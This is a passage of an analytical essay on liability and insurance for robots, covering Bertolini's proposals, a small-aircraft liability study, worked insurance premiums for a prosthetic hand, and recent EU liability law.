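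The fund could instead charge each firm according to its record. This could work well for cars, because insurers see thousands of claims and can raise the premium on a dangerous model, which then becomes harder to sell. But a year without a serious accident is mostly luck for a firm with 1,000 wearers. The fund would also have to find out which accidents the hand caused, which requires some of the investigation it was meant to avoid.

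Safety would therefore depend mainly on technical standards. In 2014, according to Bertolini, neither the European standards organisations nor the International Organization for Standardization had written one specifically for robotic prostheses. In her part of the same paper, Palmerini questioned whether private standard-setters would put social values ahead of self-interest. Even an honest committee will learn of some dangers late. If a producer discovers one first, an exemption gives it less reason to act before the standard changes.

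### The evidence from small aircraft

Bertolini cited American aviation as evidence that an exemption need not cause more accidents. He told the Parliament that the United States had exempted "commercial aircrafts", that accidents had not increased and that a failing industry had recovered. The law he had in mind, the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, was much narrower. It protected the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying scheduled passenger services. It barred claims only when an aircraft was more than 18 years old, and a new part had its own 18-year period. People who were not aboard could still sue, as could anyone who proved that the maker had knowingly misled the aviation regulator about a relevant danger. Bertolini described the Act correctly in a note to his 2015 article.

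The industry had been in trouble before the Act. President Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that production had fallen to 555 aircraft by 1993. Makers faced claims over planes built decades earlier. Output rose after the Act, but the earlier decline may have led to deaths. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that rising liability costs cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, and that the fleet aged as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. This supports Bertolini better than the example he chose, because it shows how a chilling effect can keep people using older and more dangerous machines. But the robot industry is young, so its makers do not face claims over 60 years of old products as aircraft makers did.

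For evidence on accidents, Bertolini cited *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, a working paper by the American economists Helland and Tabarrok (2008). It compared aircraft on either side of the 18-year limit and estimated that losing the right to sue reduced the probability of an accident by about 11%. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) published the final version, and Tabarrok gave its estimate as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, and pilots became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

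These results reflect the behaviour of users, meaning pilots and owners. The economists could isolate that behaviour because the manufacturers had designed the planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. Helland and Tabarrok set out the underlying problem in a model. Let L be the loss from an accident and s the share of it that the producer bears, so that the user bears 1 − s. A precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by d is worth d × L to society, but only s × d × L to a producer who takes it and (1 − s) × d × L to a user who does. No value of s gives both of them the full reward. The Act moved s to zero for old aircraft, and users took more care because they now bore the loss.

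Bertolini's fund, by contrast, would exempt the producer from the start and also compensate the user, so with a flat levy neither would bear much of the financial loss. Wearers would still want to avoid injury, but they would lack the financial pressure that apparently changed the pilots' behaviour. The aviation study therefore gives little reason to expect fewer accidents under his scheme, and it does not test whether exempt producers would design worse products.

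### Two alternatives to an exemption

The American scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had made a broader case against product liability in 2010. They argued that market pressure and regulation already make widely sold products safer, that many victims have other insurance, and that legal costs may roughly equal what victims receive. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had not shown that lawsuits add nothing to safety, and had left out the value of letting injured people hold a manufacturer to account. The first objection is persuasive, since a few studies of particular industries cannot establish that liability is useless in general. Polinsky and Shavell also limited their argument to widely sold products, because buyers and regulators learn less about the risks of rare ones. Their argument therefore supports Bertolini's case better for cars than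 for prostheses, where he wanted the more radical change.

One alternative to his exemptions is to keep ordinary product liability. In 2021 Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed another, manufacturer residual liability. A robot's operator pays for accidents caused by their own negligence, and negligent victims bear their own losses. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can show a defect. An owner who ignored a warning to repair a driverless car's brakes would pay for the crash, but if the owner and the pedestrian had both behaved sensibly, the manufacturer would pay. The manufacturer would therefore profit from any safety research that cost less than the accidents it prevented, including research that no standard required. The car's price would also reflect its remaining risk, giving buyers a reason to choose a safer model.

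For driverless cars, this rule seems better than an exemption, because their makers can spread losses over many vehicles and learn from each accident. Courts would still have to decide whether people had been careless, but they could avoid the expensive argument about whether the car had a defect. The rule suits the prosthetic hand less well, because the wearer is often both the operator and the victim. Whenever she had been careful, the producer would pay, whether she had dropped some eggs or crashed a car. A firm with 1,000 wearers would again face the occasional bill of €455,000, and could accept that risk only if an insurer was willing to cover it.

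## Insuring robots and choosing who manages the risk

An insurer can cover an occasional bill of €455,000 only if it can work out what to charge. In *On Robots and Insurance* (2016), Morachioli and colleagues, among them Bertolini, asked whether insurers could do this for robots. Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a cost the producer knows in advance. But the premium depends on how often accidents happen and how much harm they do, and a new kind of robot has no accident record. The authors thought an insurer without this information would most likely refuse to cover the risk.

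The invented firm with 1,000 wearers of a prosthetic hand shows how much the missing record matters. Its small accidents cost €45,000 a year, and each serious one costs €455,000. The earlier example assumed one serious accident a year. Suppose instead that the insurer knows only that the average lies somewhere between 0.2 a year (one every five years) and 2. The premium that just covers the expected claims is then somewhere between these two figures per wearer:

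(€45,000 + 0.2 × €455,000) ÷ 1,000 = €136

(€45,000 + 2 × €455,000) ÷ 1,000 = €955

If an insurer charges €136 and the higher accident rate is true, it will lose an average of €819,000 a year. If it charges €955 and the lower rate is true, wearers will pay about seven times what they should, and some may go without the hand. A first year without a serious accident would not establish which rate is true, because it would happen about 82% of the time at the lower rate and about 14% of the time at the higher one.

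### Why insurers cannot price the risk

Morachioli and colleagues gave three reasons why the risk was hard to assess: robots are technically complex, insurers lack data about their accidents, and nobody can be sure who will be liable. They thought insurers could reduce the first problem by working closely with designers, but did not expect this to be enough.

Their example of missing data came from their own university, Sant'Anna. From 15 June to 7 August 2010, a robot called DustCart collected sorted rubbish on request from 24 families and 10 businesses in the centre of Peccioli, a village in Tuscany. The organisers set aside part of the road for it and put up warning signs. Sant'Anna already had a policy covering demonstrations of prototypes anywhere in the world, but it bought extra cover because DustCart would be working in a public place. The insurer had no precise accident data for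 setting the additional premium. The authors considered such a contract hazardous for both sides, and acceptable for an exceptional trial but not for a robot on general sale.

Some robots already on sale had no better cover. The authors saw little difficulty with robot vacuum cleaners, which are small and have obvious risks. Existing medical policies might apply to surgical robots, but it was unclear whether insurers had accounted for the robot when setting the premium. Even the long record of car accidents may be of limited use for driverless cars. In the 2016 chapter with Palmerini in Schulze and Staudenmayer, Bertolini pointed out that motor insurers rely on the driver's age, sex and place of residence, which matter less as the car takes over the driving. New dangers such as hacking will matter more. An attack on one popular model could also cause many accidents at once, and insurers can't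 pool risks well when accidents are not independent.

The same chapter gives an example of uncertain liability. A car driving itself through a city meets unexpected traffic and signals the driver to take over, but the driver is distracted and reacts too late to prevent a crash. A court could blame the driver for reacting slowly or for choosing the automatic mode in a city. It could also blame the producer for warning the driver too late or for allowing that mode in a city. In Italy, the victim could also claim from the car's owner, even if the owner was not in the car, and the owner could then sue the driver, the producer or both.

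Legal uncertainty makes the premium harder to set because a liability insurer pays only when the law makes its customer pay. Suppose the prosthetics firm might have to pay for anywhere between 30% and 90% of the harm its hands cause. The lowest plausible premium falls to €41 (30% of €136) and the highest to €860 (90% of €955), so the highest is 21 times the lowest instead of seven. In *Insurance and Risk Management for Robotic Devices*, Bertolini (2016) treated the legal and factual problems as separate obstacles and argued that closer interaction between people and machines makes the legal one worse.

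### Hard and soft damage

Morachioli and colleagues also divided the injuries a robot might cause into "hard" damage, which is physical, and "soft" damage, which is psychological. Soft damage may develop slowly, for instance through long use of a personal care robot. The psychologist Sherry Turkle had described "nurturing machines" that make people feel compelled to feed them or keep them company. Morachioli and colleagues compared this danger to video poker addiction. They also worried that people might come to prefer artificial substitutes to natural things.

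Soft damage seems much harder to insure than a broken wrist, which has a date and a medical bill. If a lonely man becomes attached to a robot companion and stops seeing his friends, an insurer would struggle to say when the injury began or how much of his isolation the robot caused. A preference for artificial things may not be an injury any court would compensate. The authors were right to include psychological harm in a risk assessment, but an insurer would need a much narrower definition, such as a diagnosable illness.

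### Making insurance compulsory

Many countries require motorists and doctors to have insurance, and a legislator might want to do the same for robots. Morachioli and colleagues thought that this requirement alone could delay the adoption of robots. Insurers would still lack accident data. If they refuse cover, nobody can lawfully use the robot, and if they charge a high premium to protect themselves, fewer people will buy the robot.

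Italy had already made third-party insurance compulsory for operating remotely piloted civilian drones, under rules in force from 30 April 2014. Bertolini reported in the 2016 chapter that insurers had to offer contracts without the data to price them, so they based premiums on factors such as the size and cash flow of the company operating the drone. Such premiums give the company no reason to fly more safely, and a large firm that films empty fields could pay more than a small one that flies over crowds.

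But there is a good reason to make insurance compulsory even when premiums are badly calculated. A small firm may go bankrupt after one serious accident, and a victim with a perfect legal claim would then get nothing. Insurers would also gradually collect the missing data from claims. A few years of inaccurate premiums may be worth accepting for a common device such as a drone. The authors' warning is more persuasive for prostheses, because so few people wear them that the data would accumulate very slowly.

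The authors had a different objection to compulsory insurance for the owner of a fully autonomous car. EU law requires car owners to insure against harm to others. If no human can interfere with the driving, even in an emergency, they reasoned that only the producer or designer is responsible for how the car behaves. Making the owner pay for insurance would then be "completely unjustified" under the ordinary principle of fault. They also did not think that owners had more money than producers or could spread the cost more cheaply. They limited this objection to cars that need no human supervision, and thought existing insurance might be adequate until such cars arrived.

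In 2014 Bertolini had proposed that the owner of a driverless car should buy the insurance. His later objection is odd because it relies on fault, which he considered a poor guide to who should pay. In the 2016 chapter he was again more favourable to compulsory insurance for driverless cars, because a large market would make it easy to spread the cost. He wanted the law to say clearly whether the owner or the producer was liable, and added in a note that prices and demand would determine who ultimately paid for the insurance.

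That note weakens the objection further. Suppose cover costs €300 a year and the owner keeps the car for ten years. She pays €3,000 if she buys the policy herself, and about the same if the producer buys it and adds the full cost to the price of the car. But a producer that pays for accidents has a direct reason to correct a fault in every car it has sold, while an owner can only reduce the risk by choosing a safer model, maintaining it and installing updates. This is a better argument for making the producer insure a fully autonomous car than the one about fault.

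### Testing and legal reform

To fill the gap in the data, Morachioli and colleagues proposed more testing in realistic surroundings, including special areas where regulators relax the normal rules. Such tests can reveal common problems, but a small trial provides little evidence about rare accidents. By a statistical rule of thumb, if n days pass without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n a day. The DustCart trial lasted 54 days. If one robot had worked every day without an accident, its true rate could still be as high as about 20 accidents a year (3 ÷ 54 × 365). If a thousand robots had done the same, that limit would fall to about 0.02 a year for each robot, but a trial of that size is close to putting the product on the market.

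The authors accepted this for prostheses and exoskeletons, which people use in so many different places that only ordinary use would provide reliable data. They recognised that collecting data this way is an experiment on human beings, so it would need informed consent and ethics committee approval.

In the 2016 chapter, Bertolini suggested another source of data. Many robots send information to their producers, and he thought the law might require owners to share it anonymously in return for maintenance, updates and safety monitoring. Insurers could then have a record that kept growing after any trial had ended. Producers would also have more control over robots they had already sold, because they could find and correct faults. But anonymity would be hard to maintain, because a home robot's records may identify a family even without a name, and an insurer investigating an accident needs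 to know which robot was involved.

Better data would not settle who is liable. Morachioli and colleagues thought existing rules already applied to robots, so there was no "legal gap". They wanted lawyers to predict how courts would apply those rules to a particular device, and then to propose better rules where necessary.

In the chapter, Bertolini proposed that compensation should come from the party best placed to identify risks, manage them and keep down administrative costs. Depending on the device, lawmakers could apply this principle through a no-fault scheme, compulsory insurance or "absolute" liability, possibly with a cap on damages.

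A rule that made the prosthetics firm pay for all the harm its hands caused would remove the uncertainty about whether it had to pay for 30% or 90%. The premium would again lie between €136 and €955. The firm would probably pay more than before, but its insurer would face a narrower range, which only accident data could narrow further.

### The risk-management approach in European policy

In February 2017 the European Parliament named the approach in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation. Parliament wanted the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which holds liable the person able to minimise a risk and deal with its effects, instead of the person who was negligent. Strict liability is one of the main ways to put Bertolini's approach into practice, so the two are not alternatives.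 Parliament also gave autonomy more weight than he did, suggesting that the more autonomous a robot was, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

Bertolini (2020) made the approach much more definite in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. For each class of technology that needed reform, Bertolini proposed that the law name in advance the one party best able to identify the risk, control it and spread its cost, and make that party strictly liable to the victim. That party could then recover money from whoever had caused the accident, through recourse or under a contract. Bertolini compared this with EU consumer law, which lets a customer take a faulty product back to the shop even though the shop did not make it.

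In the study, Bertolini proposed no change to the rules for industrial robots, because an injured factory worker could already claim from the employer or social insurance, and the employer could pursue the robot's maker. For AI systems that help with medical diagnosis, he wanted to protect doctors from direct liability and make the hospital or the producer pay. He still believed that reputation and safety rules often prevent accidents better than liability does, and doubted that compulsory insurance was always the right solution. But his recommendations for cars no longer included the exemption for certified producers that he had suggested in 2014.

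Lawmakers may not know in advance who the best risk manager is. For driverless cars, Bertolini narrowed the choice to the producer or the owner but did not pick between them. His answer to this difficulty was that the party who pays first need not bear the final cost, because it can pass that cost on through prices, contracts and recourse.

This answer makes a wrong choice less harmful, but the choice still matters. If the law names the owner, the owner's insurer may still have to prove that the car was defective to recover from the producer. The approach spares the victim this expensive dispute but leaves it to the insurer, which can afford it better than an injured pedestrian can. Bertolini also conceded that the choice might affect whether manufacturers develop cars with no human driver or cars in which automation is optional.

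In 2020 Bertolini criticised proposals to divide AI into high-risk and low-risk systems, partly because nobody had the data to measure the risks. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a new study for the same committee, he advocated strict liability for high-risk systems, still with a single operator responsible for paying. By then the EU's AI Act of 2024 had given "high-risk" a legal definition, which made the category easier to apply, though not necessarily a better measure of danger.

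European law has not adopted this rule. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation in fault claims but would not have introduced strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against the owners and operators of robots therefore still depend mainly on national law, which varies by country.

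The new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern those already sold. The new directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, which includes some of what Morachioli and colleagues called soft damage. Courts can order a producer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In 2020 Bertolini wrote that easier proof and the removal of the development risk defence, among other changes, would bring product liability closer to his approach. The new directive makes proof easier but keeps the defence, although member states may exclude it in some circumstances. A person injured by a new robot in 2027 will have a better chance against its producer, but her claim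 will still depend on a defect, and she may still have to work out which of several firms to sue.
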